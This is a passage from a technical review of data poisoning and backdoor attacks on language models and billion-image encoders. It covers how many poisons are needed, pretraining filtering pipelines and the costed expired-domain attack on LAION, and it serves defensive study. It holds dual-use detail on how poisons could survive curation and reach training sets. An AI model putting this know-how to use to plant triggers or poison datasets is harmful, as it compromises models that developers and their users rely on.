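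*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports an earlier test in which the same 100 poisons caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that a second attack in that paper, meant to make the model worse at other tasks, did less damage to the largest model, which had 11 billion parameters. The evidence suggests that larger models are easier to backdoor, with exceptions, and most of it comes from fine-tuning.

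### Replications and objections from 2026

Anthropic left open whether a near-constant number of poisons would work for behaviors more complex than gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behavior but did not vary the dataset. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them to operate a computer through typed commands. The poisons taught the models to run a command of the attacker's choice when the trigger appeared. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

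At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, attack success rose with model size from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 percent for a trigger that occurs in ordinary file paths, but only from 2.1 to 4.0 to 10.5 percent for a trigger made of rare characters. The rare-character attack was much weaker at lower poison rates. In single runs of the largest model, its success fell from 20.0 percent at the full rate to 0.8 percent at a tenth of that rate. At a rate of 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, success was 1.4 percent, a slight rise that Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

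These 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably caused gibberish in a dataset more than twice as large. The comparison is imperfect because Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor before any fine-tuning, but a backdoor that has to produce a specific command still seems to need many times more poison than one that only has to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens throughout, so their results are evidence about the starting count but not about α.

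In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) raise the most direct objection to a constant poison count. They instructed one language model to favor a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, while writing short, ordinary-looking answers. After they removed every reference to the subject, a second model trained on those answers still picked up the preference. Success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples worked as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000.

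Taken alone, that comparison implies an α of 1. But it covers only a doubling of the dataset, at a poison rate of 40 percent. The preference also had no trigger, so every clean answer worked against the poisons, as clean images did in the attack by Shan and colleagues, which also had no trigger.

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can either strengthen or weaken backdoors in language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model told to answer only in German. The prompts all came from a user named Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, it answered him in German 72 percent of the time. When they replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, the effect disappeared.

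With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisons. More clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch held less than one poison. This could matter at a billion images, where 650 poisons would leave most batches without any. The pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues were well past that point, with one poisoned document per billion tokens in the largest, and the models still learned the backdoor. So having poison in few batches doesn't prevent a backdoor in general, though it may when the signal is faint, as with the number lists, which contain no German.

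None of these papers repeats the pretraining experiment with a fixed poison count and a growing dataset, so the result still comes from one set of runs that tested one simple behavior.

### How language models differ from image encoders

In the pretraining runs, each model processed every poisoned document once, so 250 documents meant 250 exposures. Saha and colleagues trained their encoders for 200 passes over ImageNet-100, so 650 poisoned images meant 130,000 exposures, each with different crops and colors. The language results concern a fixed poison count at a fixed number of passes. If an image attack depends on total exposures, an encoder trained in a single pass would need 130,000 poisoned images to match this, even if clean data did not dilute the attack.

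Text also lets the attacker teach the behavior more directly. In a poisoned document, several hundred gibberish tokens follow the trigger, and learning to predict them trains the model to do what the attacker wants. An unlabeled image doesn't include the desired output. Adding a false caption teaches the behavior more directly than the image alone, but less directly than poisoned text.

When an attack aims to make a language model produce gibberish, almost any gibberish counts as a success. A triggered image, by contrast, has to land in one particular category's region of the embedding space, and that region may shrink as the encoder learns finer distinctions. The weak results with a specific command suggest that a precise target makes the attack harder even in text.

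In the main language-model runs, the model grew in proportion to the data. An image encoder scaled the same way from ImageNet-100 to a billion images would become about 7,900 times larger. If the extra parameters helped the language models learn from a fixed number of poisons, an encoder that grew less than its dataset would get less of that help, and its α could be higher than the α measured on text.

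## Theory of when extra clean data weakens an attack

The language model experiments fit a scaling exponent below about 0.25, while the ImageNet comparison fits any exponent from 0.3 to 1.3. Theory can help explain this gap by showing how clean data affects a planted link during training and which of those effects grow with the dataset.

### Clean images that carry no evidence about the trigger

Suppose the trigger is a colored square that appears in no clean image. An encoder that links the square to Rottweilers then handles every clean image as well as an encoder without the link, so training on more clean images wouldn't remove it. If this is right, the number of poisons an attack needs depends on how many examples it takes to learn the link, not on the size of the dataset.

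Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a version of this for classifiers with two labels. They assume that clean data leaves some of the model's input features at zero, that the trigger switches one of those features on, and that the attacker labels the poisons falsely. They also assume that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training set. The poisons are a random sample of triggered inputs, and a classifier that gets a large enough random sample right will get most other inputs of the same kind right too. Up to a constant factor, a large enough sample is

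k = (V + log(1/δ)) / η

where η is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labelings the model can fit. The dataset size N does not appear. Manoj and Blum point out that the poisons can therefore be a vanishingly small fraction of the training set.

The proof applies to a learner that fits every example, including 650 poisons among a billion images. An encoder that passes over its data once is not guaranteed to do this, and it has no labels to fit. The formula also contains V, which grows with the model. Developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, so k could rise with dataset size, though the formula gives a sufficient number of poisons, which may be far above the minimum.

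Clean data can even help the attacker, as in the digit experiment of Clarke and colleagues. To explain it, they propose a small regression model in which the learner can attribute the planted behavior either to the trigger or to the kind of task on which it appeared. The fraction of the behavior that the trigger ends up eliciting is

L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_c is the number of clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely they resemble the poisons. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for the model to learn to associate the behavior with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisons alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. With unlimited clean data, L approaches 1/(1 + c/k), which depends only on the poison count k.

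Clean data that doesn't resemble the poisons has no such benefit. When Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 digits from classes they had never poisoned, the backdoor's success rate fell from 9.8 to 6.2 percent. Most of a billion web images would be similarly unrelated to the poisons. The regression model also leaves out the optimizer and the effect of having very few poisons per batch, and an encoder trained without labels has no separate behavior to attribute to anything. The model is mainly useful here for showing that extra clean data doesn't always weaken an attack.

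### When clean data does oppose the trigger

The argument weakens if clean images sometimes resemble the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a model of this case exactly in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. Their clean examples form two noisy clusters, one for each label, and some of the noise lies along the direction in which the trigger shifts an image. A classifier that reacts to the trigger therefore makes some errors on clean data, and training balances those errors against errors on the poisoned examples.

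In this model, success at small poison rates depends only on ε × s² if the classifier is linear, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the source class and s is the strength of the trigger. If the classifier can learn a feature that detects the trigger, success depends only on ε × s⁴. This favors the attacker, because doubling the trigger's strength then cuts the required poison rate by a factor of 16 instead of 4.

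Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant poison counts in language models, but the link is weaker than they suggest. At a fixed trigger strength, the product stays the same only if the poison fraction ε does, which is the constant-rate rule. Keeping 650 poisons while the dataset grows from ImageNet-100 to a billion images lowers ε by a factor of 7,900, so the trigger would have to become about 9 times stronger with feature learning and 89 times stronger without it. The language-model experiments used the same trigger at every size. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it cannot represent a minimum poison count. The tests that support it used poison fractions from 1 to 36 percent.

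The two theories disagree because Manoj and Blum assume that clean data is exactly zero on the trigger's feature, while Seddik and Seddik assume that it varies there. A square of random colors probably fits the first assumption better, but larger collections contain more look-alikes. If one clean image in a million contained something that the encoder treated as the square, ImageNet-100 would probably contain none, while a billion images would contain 1,000, more than the 650 poisons. These look-alikes would appear on many different subjects and pull the trigger away from any one category.

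Nobody has measured how often this happens for the patches in these attacks. Rare triggers aren't always better, as Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger showed.

### How the trigger and the category come to share a region

A supervised classifier can learn a backdoor without placing triggered images near the target category, because the false label links the trigger to that category. Li and colleagues trained a supervised classifier with their CTRL poisons and reached a success rate of 100 percent, yet in a plot of its internal features the triggered images formed a cluster well apart from the target category. In an encoder trained with SimCLR, the two groups overlapped. An encoder trained without labels can connect the two groups only by placing them close to each other, so a theory of dilution has to explain what keeps them together.

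Li and colleagues give an argument based on two properties of well-trained encoders. Alignment means that two views of the same image have nearly the same embedding, with a similarity of at least 1 − d for some small d. Uniformity means that embeddings of unrelated images spread evenly over a sphere, so in high dimensions their similarity is close to zero. The argument also assumes that the embedding of a triggered image is a weighted mixture,

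f(triggered x) = (1 − w) f(x) + w f(r)

where x is the clean image, r is the trigger and w is the trigger's weight.

Take a poisoned picture of the target category. Its two views must have a similarity of at least 1 − d. Multiplying out the mixture gives a term for the image with itself, a term for the trigger with itself, and cross terms between the image and the trigger. The first two kinds of term can contribute at most (1 − w)² + w². The cross terms have to supply the rest, which requires

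sim(f(x), f(r)) ≥ 1 − d / (2w(1 − w))

So the trigger's embedding has to lie close to that of the target image. Now put the trigger on an unrelated picture. By uniformity, the picture's own content contributes about zero similarity to the target, and the expected total is at least

w − d / (2(1 − w))

With w = 0.7 and d = 0.1, this is 0.53. The triggered picture's similarity to its own category is about 1 − w, or 0.3, so it is closer to the target.

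Dataset size is not in the derivation, but it can affect the result through d. The derivation assumes that training has already aligned the two views of the poisoned pictures. With w = 0.5, it gives no guarantee on the similarity between trigger and target once d reaches 0.5. An encoder that has processed each poisoned picture only once may align most ordinary pictures well but the poisoned ones badly.

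The mixture assumption can also fail, because an encoder with enough capacity could give triggered Rottweilers a region of their own and still align their views perfectly. The argument compares the target only with the triggered picture's original category. In a larger collection, other categories may lie close to the target, and the encoder could place the triggered picture in one of them, as happened with many among the dog breeds of ImageNet-1k.

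### Exposures and batches

The table compares the standard setup on ImageNet-100 with a single pass over a billion images in larger batches, using the same 650 poisons.

| | ImageNet-100 | One billion images |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 256 | 4,096 |
| Poisons per batch | 1.3 | 0.0027, or one in about 376 batches |
| Passes over the data | 200 | 1 |
| Total exposures | 130,000 | 650 |
| Weight updates | about 99,000 | about 244,000 |
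| Updates with at least one poison | about 72,000 | about 650 |

Total exposures fall by a factor of 200, and the number of updates that include a poison falls by a factor of about 110. Each poisoned update is also weaker on average, because a single poison makes up 0.02 percent of a batch of 4,096, while the 1.3 poisons in a typical batch of 256 make up 0.5 percent. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which offsets part of this weakening.

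If the encoder needs those 130,000 exposures regardless of dataset size, the attacker needs 130,000 poisons for a single pass over the data, 13,000 for ten passes and 1,300 for a hundred. At a billion images, 130,000 poisons is a rate of 0.013 percent, about 40 times lower than the benchmark rate. For a fixed number of passes, the number of poisons needed still doesn't grow with the dataset, but in all three cases it is larger than 650.

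The ImageNet experiments of Saha and colleagues are evidence that exposures alone don't explain why attacks weaken. Their two runs with 1,300 poisons both had about 260,000 exposures, so success would not have fallen between them if only exposures mattered.

The required number of exposures may also be well below 130,000. The composite attack peaked within 50 to 100 passes over ImageNet-100, or about 32,000 to 65,000 exposures, and then often weakened. Li and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 for 600 to 1,000 passes and found that training length had little effect on CTRL's success, which stayed above 75 percent with SimCLR. With 500 poisons, those runs had 300,000 to 500,000 exposures, so they show that the benefit of repetition levels off but not how many exposures that takes.

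Captioned models and language models need far fewer poisons, because each one trains the model on the target more directly. In the two captioned experiments with 75 poisons, the model with more exposures to them had the stronger backdoor, as the hypothesis predicts, though other settings differed too.

Repeated exposures to one poisoned image may strengthen an attack less than exposures to new ones. Two hundred passes over 650 poisoned images show the encoder the same 650 backgrounds, while one pass over 130,000 different poisons would show it much more variety. If that variety helps the attack, a single pass would need fewer than 130,000 poisons. A test could train encoders on the same poisoned ImageNet-1k for different numbers of passes, adjusting the poison count to keep exposures equal. The shortest runs would need a clean encoder for comparison, because an encoder trained briefly is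 worse at everything. Nobody has published such a test, or one that plants a known number of poisons in the training data of an image-only encoder trained for a single pass.

### Forgetting between exposures

Each clean batch changes weights that the backdoor also uses, so the link may fade between one poisoned image and the next. In a toy model of how this affects scaling, each exposure to a poisoned image adds a fixed amount b to the link's strength, and each batch removes a fraction λ of the current strength.

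If the link fades so slowly that little is lost over the whole run, its final strength is b times the number of exposures. Adding clean data doesn't weaken it. If it fades quickly compared with the length of training, the strength settles at

b × r / λ

where r is the number of poisons per batch. The total count no longer matters, because the model has forgotten the early poisons by the time training ends. Forgetting can thus turn a rule about counts into a rule about rates.

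With quick forgetting, 650 poisons in a billion images would produce a link about 490 times weaker than on ImageNet-100, because r, the average number of poisons per batch, falls from 1.3 to 0.0027. Restoring r to 1.3 with batches of 4,096 would take about 320,000 poisons. If a larger batch also shrinks the effect of each poison in proportion, the attack would again need the full 5.1 million.

The evidence on forgetting comes from language models. Souly and colleagues found that a fully learned backdoor faded only slowly over at least 1,700 further clean updates, more than four times the average gap of 376 batches in the example above. A partly learned backdoor may fade faster, but the attack also worked in their runs from scratch, which had long stretches of clean text between poisons. Image encoders could behave differently, because heavy cropping and color changes make each exposure noisier.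 Scarce poisons aren't the only possible cause of fading, since the composite attack lost strength on ImageNet-100 even with more than one poison per batch.

### More clean images of the target category

Clean pictures of the target category can weaken an attack even though they don't contain the trigger. When a contrastive method such as SimCLR puts a triggered Rottweiler and a clean one in the same batch, the encoder can lower its loss by using the trigger square to tell them apart, which moves the square's representation away from the category's.

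How often this happens depends on the batch size and on how common the category is. With 650 clean Rottweilers in ImageNet-100, a batch of 256 contains 1.3 of them on average. With a billion images, a batch of 4,096 would contain 0.04 images of a category that makes up one image in 100,000, and 41 of one that makes up one in a hundred. This repulsion would therefore almost vanish for a rare target and become much stronger for a common one. BYOL does not push images apart, and the original attack did better on it than on MoCo v2, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

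Extra clean pictures can also weaken the attack by teaching the encoder the category itself. Once the encoder can match two views by the dog's face or coat, the square helps less. Dai and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why the composite attack failed on CIFAR-10.

Neither effect implies the one-to-one matching behind the constant-share rule, and that rule also fits the cat experiment on ImageNet-1k poorly. Under a rule based on the category, the effect of dilution could stop growing long before a billion images, because once the encoder recognizes Rottweilers well, the next 10,000 pictures of them may change little.

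### The most poisons that any defense can tolerate

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* conjectures that about N/m poisons would reduce any defender's learner to guessing on a given test input, where m is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs. It assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can remove examples as well as insert them.

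Intuitively, if N/m of the N examples are poisons, a random sample of m examples contains about one, so a learner that needs m examples to learn the task can hardly avoid the poison. The researchers proved the conjecture for several simplified problems. In one of them, a perfect feature extractor has already sorted the inputs into C clusters, and the learner only has to learn each cluster's label. It needs on the order of C clean examples, and changing on the order of N/C examples defeats it.

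Deep Partition Aggregation, a known defense, comes close to this limit. It splits the training set into separate groups, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote, so one added poison can corrupt only the group it falls into. If a billion images formed 1,000 groups of a million each and the classifiers all agreed, changing the result would take about 500 poisons. With 10,000 groups of 100,000 images, it would take about 5,000. For a given group size, the number of poisons the defense can tolerate grows in proportion to the dataset.

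Developers ordinarily train a single encoder on all the data instead, so every poison affects the same weights. The vote also needs classifiers that share a set of labels, but separately trained encoders produce embeddings that can't be compared with each other.

The limit applies to the best defense, not to ordinary training, so it can grow linearly with the dataset while the number of poisons needed to backdoor an ordinary run stays constant. Earlier work cited by the researchers also suggests that a defense exists whenever the number of poisons grows more slowly than the dataset. A few hundred poisons could backdoor an ordinary billion-image encoder even if a suitable defense would have stopped them. For a fixed task, the conjecture also implies that the strongest possible attacker never needs α above 1, although a particular attack may.

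The conjecture concerns one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attacks on overall accuracy, because poisons that cause an error on one input may not affect another, and one set may not be able to cause errors on all of them. A backdoor largely avoids this difficulty because every input the attacker cares about contains the same trigger, so the same poisons can work on all of them.

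### Damage to overall quality

The theory of Halder and colleagues concerns damage to overall quality. They define the damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, compared with a clean model of the same size and training schedule, and find that it roughly follows

damage = C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned fraction of the tokens. Their poisons do contain a fixed trigger, followed by gibberish or by French text, but they do not measure how well the trigger works. They also used larger poison fractions than most backdoor studies.

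A simple argument predicts a = 2. A small share of poison shifts the trained weights by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model minimizes a smooth loss, so a small shift raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift's size. However, Halder and colleagues measured non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time. They prove that a smooth loss cannot produce such exponents, and trace them to rare examples with unusually large influence.

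They then solve a simplified regression problem in which each example informs the model about only one of many features, and training limits the influence of extreme examples. When each feature has only a few clean examples, a single poison can dominate the feature it hits, so the damage is large on a few features and absent on the rest. When every feature has many clean examples, they outweigh the poisons, and the damage is small but spread over all features. For one choice of how common extreme examples are, a is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Simulations match both values, but the connection to real language models depends on further assumptions that they do not prove.

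More clean data protects a feature only if the data contains that feature, and almost no clean images contain a backdoor trigger. Adding a billion ordinary photographs would therefore protect the encoder's representation of dogs much more than its response to a trigger such as a colored square.

Damage to overall quality and backdoor success can therefore follow different rules. Keeping 650 poisons while moving from ImageNet-100 to a billion images would cut the damage to overall quality by a factor of about 89 if a is 0.5, and by 7,900 if a is 1. In Seddik and Seddik's model, when the poisoned fraction ε is small, the backdoor's success rises in proportion to ε, while clean accuracy changes only in proportion to ε². A poison rate too low to affect a developer's quality tests may still be enough to plant a trigger.

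## How billion-image encoders are trained and how many poisons could reach them

The number of exposures an attacker gets in a real training run depends on how many of their images survive filtering and how many passes the developers make over the data. The developers' papers give enough detail to calculate the number of passes, but estimating how many poisons survive takes more guesswork.

### Passes over the data

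In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*, Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained SEER on random public Instagram images without filtering them or removing duplicates. They made a single pass over one billion images, using 122,000 weight updates on batches of 8,192 images.

Most later developers kept only part of a larger pool of images. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta encoder trained on 142 million images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, whose developers started with about 17 billion Instagram images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the Web-SSL encoders, which were trained on two billion images from MetaCLIP, a web collection assembled for models trained with captions, but without the captions. Two newer examples are Pixio (Yang,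 Li and colleagues, *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, 2025) and LingBot-Vision (*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, 2026).

| Encoder | Raw pool | Images kept | Images processed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 benchmark | 126,700 | 126,700 | 25 million | 200 |
| SEER | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 |
| DINOv2 | 1.3 billion | 142 million | 1.9 billion | 13.5 |
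| Web-SSL | MetaCLIP web crawl | 2 billion | 2 to 8 billion | 1 to 4 |
| DINOv3 | 17 billion | 1.7 billion, plus smaller sets | 4.1 billion | about 2 |
| Pixio | 2 billion | 2 billion, sampled unevenly | 20 billion | about 10 |
| LingBot-Vision | 2 billion | 161 million | under 1.4 billion | under 9 |

For DINOv2 and DINOv3, the number of images processed is the batch size times the number of updates in the main training phase, excluding a later refinement phase. The figure for LingBot-Vision comes from its developers' statement that it used less than a third of DINOv3's training samples.

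These runs make 15 to 200 times fewer passes over their data than the benchmark because compute budgets grow much more slowly than datasets. SEER's dataset is about 7,900 times the size of ImageNet-100, but its training processed about 40 times as many images as the benchmark's, counting repeats. Fan and colleagues made 300 passes over ImageNet-1k for comparison, but one pass over two billion web images in their main runs.

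If only the number of exposures mattered, matching the benchmark's 130,000 poison exposures would take 130,000 poisons for SEER, which trains in a single pass, about 59,000 for DINOv3, and about 9,600 for DINOv2.

Each exposure to a poisoned image may have a larger effect in these runs than on the benchmark, because SEER's training cuts six crops from each image and DINOv3's cuts ten, while MoCo v2 compares two views. But most of the extra crops are small, so many would miss a trigger that covers 5 percent of the image.

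Some images are also seen far more often than the average within a run. In DINOv3's training, one batch in ten contained only images from ImageNet-1k. The 1.3 million images in that set were drawn about 410 million times in total, or 320 passes, while the 1.7 billion web images got at most 2.2 passes. Yang and colleagues criticize this practice and put the extra repetition of benchmark images at up to 100 times. A poison inside ImageNet-1k would therefore get about as many exposures as in the benchmark experiments. Someone posting pictures online could not put it there, though the operator of a download mirror might.

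The training method also matters. SEER, DINOv2, DINOv3 and LingBot-Vision all learn by matching different views of an image, which the attack seems to exploit. The patch attack of Saha and colleagues barely worked on the MAE encoder. Pixio is also a masked autoencoder, so its ten passes may not help an attacker much.

Many users also never run the network trained directly on the web images. DINOv2, DINOv3 and Pixio trained their largest model first and then trained smaller ones to imitate it. Saha and colleagues nearly erased a backdoor this way, but they used only clean images for the imitation. A developer who reuses the original web collection would expose the smaller model to the triggers too.

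### How many poisons survive filtering

The filtering of a web collection can be summed up in one number, the survival fraction s. It is the number of copies of poisoned images in the final training set divided by the number of poisoned images the attacker placed in the raw pool. If the attacker places p images, then

k = s × p

To build the DINOv2 training set, Oquab and colleagues began with about 1.3 billion web images. Removing near-duplicates left 1.1 billion, and removing images too similar to their evaluation datasets left 744 million. They then picked the images that most resembled those in a group of curated datasets, including ImageNet and Google Landmarks. These filled about 125 million places in the training set, and the curated datasets supplied the other 17 million. Averaged over the original pool, s was about 0.1.

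For any one category, s could be far from the average. The pipeline retrieved the 32 most similar web images for each of the 1.28 million ImageNet-1k training photographs, or about 41,000 per class. The total is exactly 32 times the number of photographs, so the pipeline apparently counted a web image again each time it matched another photograph. If one web image in 100,000 showed a Rottweiler, the pool of 744 million would contain about 7,400 of them. If those images filled all 41,000 places for the class, each would enter the training set five or six times on average. For a subject unlike anything in the curated datasets, s could be close to zero.

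Retrieval of this kind would copy clean and poisoned Rottweilers alike, so it could multiply the number of poisons without changing the share of Rottweiler images that are poisoned. But the software compares images by their embeddings, so a trigger that shifts an image's embedding would change how often the software picks that image, by an amount nobody has measured.

Removing duplicates makes poisoning harder, since many copies of one poisoned picture would be reduced to a single copy. The benchmark method, which pastes a trigger onto ImageNet photographs, might fail entirely, because the DINOv2 pipeline discards web images that are too similar to the evaluation data.

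For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues kept 1.7 billion of 17 billion images, also about a tenth. They sorted the pool into nested clusters, with 25,000 at the top level, and took a balanced sample from them. An equal quota for each top-level cluster would be about 68,000 images. A smaller cluster would then be kept almost whole, while one with ten million images would keep under 1 percent. Balancing would therefore thin out common subjects much more than rare ones. If the trigger made the poisons form their own cluster, they could survive at a higher rate than the clean pictures of the target category.

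For Pixio, Yang and colleagues trained a first model on the raw data, measured its reconstruction error on every image, and accepted each image with a probability that rose with the error. They also dropped images with little variety of color, which are often pictures of text. The value of s therefore depends on the individual image.

SEER did not filter its images, so a posted image only had to be sampled at random to enter the training data. The developers refreshed the image pool every 90 days.

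This kind of selection will probably become more common, because it improves the encoder. In a shorter test by Siméoni and colleagues, accuracy on a benchmark of plant and animal species rose from 70.1 percent with raw data to 87.0 percent with their curated mixture.

Random filtering raises the number of poisons an attacker must place under the constant-count rule but not under the constant-rate rule. If a developer keeps a random tenth of the pool, the poison count falls by a factor of ten and the poison rate stays the same. Under the constant-count rule, an attacker who needs 650 surviving poisons would then have to place 6,500. Under the constant-rate rule, the attacker would have to poison 0.5 percent of the raw pool however much the developer threw away, which is 85 million images for DINOv3's pool.

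A developer can also screen for poisons directly. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) treats the DINOv2 pipeline and two pipelines for captioned data as possible entry points for poisoned images. It proposes a detector that checks a dataset before training, and tests it on 176,200 images with three kinds of attack. Such a detector would lower s, but the tests don't show by how much in a collection of a billion images.

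### What $60 could have bought

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of how many poisoned images an attacker could supply. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images. Some of the domains expire, and anyone who buys one can serve any image at the old addresses to everyone who downloads the dataset later.

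LAION-400M is a list of 408 million captioned images. In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in it and in nine other datasets, each time from two data centers. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. In LAION-400M, 0.71 percent of the images were on expired domains. They then checked which domains were for sale and ranked them by the number of images per dollar. At prices from July 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05 percent, about 200,000 images.

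The 40,000-image estimate combines domain records with price lists; the researchers did not buy that many domains. They bought six from each dataset and logged the requests, which showed that people were still downloading the datasets. LAION-400M had at least ten downloads a month, and across all ten datasets the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned an error message instead of images, so they poisoned nobody's data.

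They simulated such poisons on their own computers by replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M and training a model on the images and captions for 32 passes. The images they replaced were on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. They chose images whose captions already suited the attack, since the owner of a domain cannot change the captions in the list. The model mislabeled a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. In a second test, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

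This simulation used 408 million pairs, about 27 times as many as the largest runs by Carlini and Terzis, and is the closest thing to a poisoning test at a billion images. It shows that 1,000 poisons can be enough for 408 million pairs, but it provides little evidence about α. Carlini and Terzis got 40 percent success with one poison per million pairs, and the LAION simulation got 60 percent with about 2.5 per million, which even a constant-rate rule could explain. The LAION attack also had no trigger, and in the earlier work a backdoor took about 100 times as many poisons as the attack on a single picture.

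### Comparing 40,000 images with the scaling rules

The table applies the scaling rules to a dataset the size of LAION-400M, again starting from 650 poisons on ImageNet-100, and compares the results with 40,800 images, exactly 0.01 percent of the list.

| Rule | Poisons needed in 408 million images | 40,800 images as a multiple of the need |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (α = 1) | about 2.1 million | 0.02 |
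| Slow growth, α = 0.5 | about 37,000 | 1.1 |
| Slow growth, α = 0.1 | about 1,500 | 28 |
| Constant count (α = 0) | 650 | 63 |
| Constant share, category is 1 image in 100,000 | about 4,100 | 10 |
| Constant share, category is 1 image in a million | about 410 | 100 |

An attacker with $60 could have bought enough images if α is below about 0.5, and one with $1,000 could have if α is below about 0.7. Both thresholds fall within the range of 0.3 to 1.3 that is consistent with the ImageNet runs. Even under the constant-rate rule, an attacker could in principle have obtained enough images, because the expired domains together hosted about 2.9 million. However, not all of those domains were for sale, and buying millions of images would have cost far more than $1,000.

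Training for fewer passes would make the attack harder. If an image-only encoder needed 130,000 exposures to poisoned images, 40,800 poisons would provide only about a third of them in one pass, but would provide enough in four passes, the length of the longest Web-SSL run.

It is harder to say whether an attacker could supply this many images to the encoders in the first table. SEER and DINOv3 used Instagram posts, so an attacker would have had to post the pictures from accounts on the platform instead of buying expired domains, and the DINOv3 pool had already passed through Instagram's content moderation. Oquab and colleagues took image links from an archive of crawled web pages and then downloaded the images, so an attacker could in principle have bought a domain between the crawl and the download. But with an average s of 0.1, their filtering would have left about 4,000 of 40,000 such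 images.

### What dataset maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so a downloader can recompute it and discard images that don't match. Six datasets now include hashes: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, Conceptual Captions and its successor CC12M. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

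Checking hashes also rejects legitimate images, because honest websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A developer who applies the check strictly loses two thirds of the dataset. Three datasets released after the first version of the study have no hashes.

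A hash also protects only against changes made after the maintainers indexed the image. It does not protect against a trigger that was already in the image, which is the case Saha and colleagues considered.

### Looking for poisons in existing data

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They looked for traces of one by searching for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, they found one match among the domains hosting more than ten images, and it belonged to a domain reseller who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found no matches in copies of LAION-400M from November 2021, April 2022 and August 2022.

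The search would have missed other kinds of poisoning. The LAION check compared embeddings, and by August 2022 about 183 million LAION images had changed at least slightly, too many to inspect. The researchers looked at a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes. The check also could not detect poisons that were online before the dataset's release, and it did not examine the encoders trained on the data. It is therefore weak evidence that no deployed image encoder contains a planted backdoor.

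There is better evidence of a backdoor that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues ran their detection method on Conceptual Captions, with no poisons added, and found a pattern that acted as a trigger. The same backdoor was present in a popular model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains models on captioned images. So a pattern that repeats by chance in a few million web images can teach a model a backdoor, and the model can be released with it.

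The accident involved captions, so it doesn't show that an image-only encoder would have learned the same link. Many accidental patterns of this kind also come from near-copies of one image, such as the reseller's advertisement. DINOv2's duplicate removal would reduce these copies to a single image, while SEER's training would have used all of them.

Huang and colleagues detect poisons by looking for images whose embeddings have few close neighbors. Checking a few million images takes about 15 minutes on four GPUs. If the time grew in proportion to the dataset, a billion images would take about three days. The embeddings come from a model trained on the suspect data, so a developer would have to train once to find the poisons and again without them, and the extra training would take more compute than the search. The method also relies on poisons being outliers, and Huang and colleagues tested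 it on poisoned image-caption pairs. In a successful image-only attack, the embeddings of triggered images lie close to those of ordinary images in the target category, so the poisons may be harder to detect.
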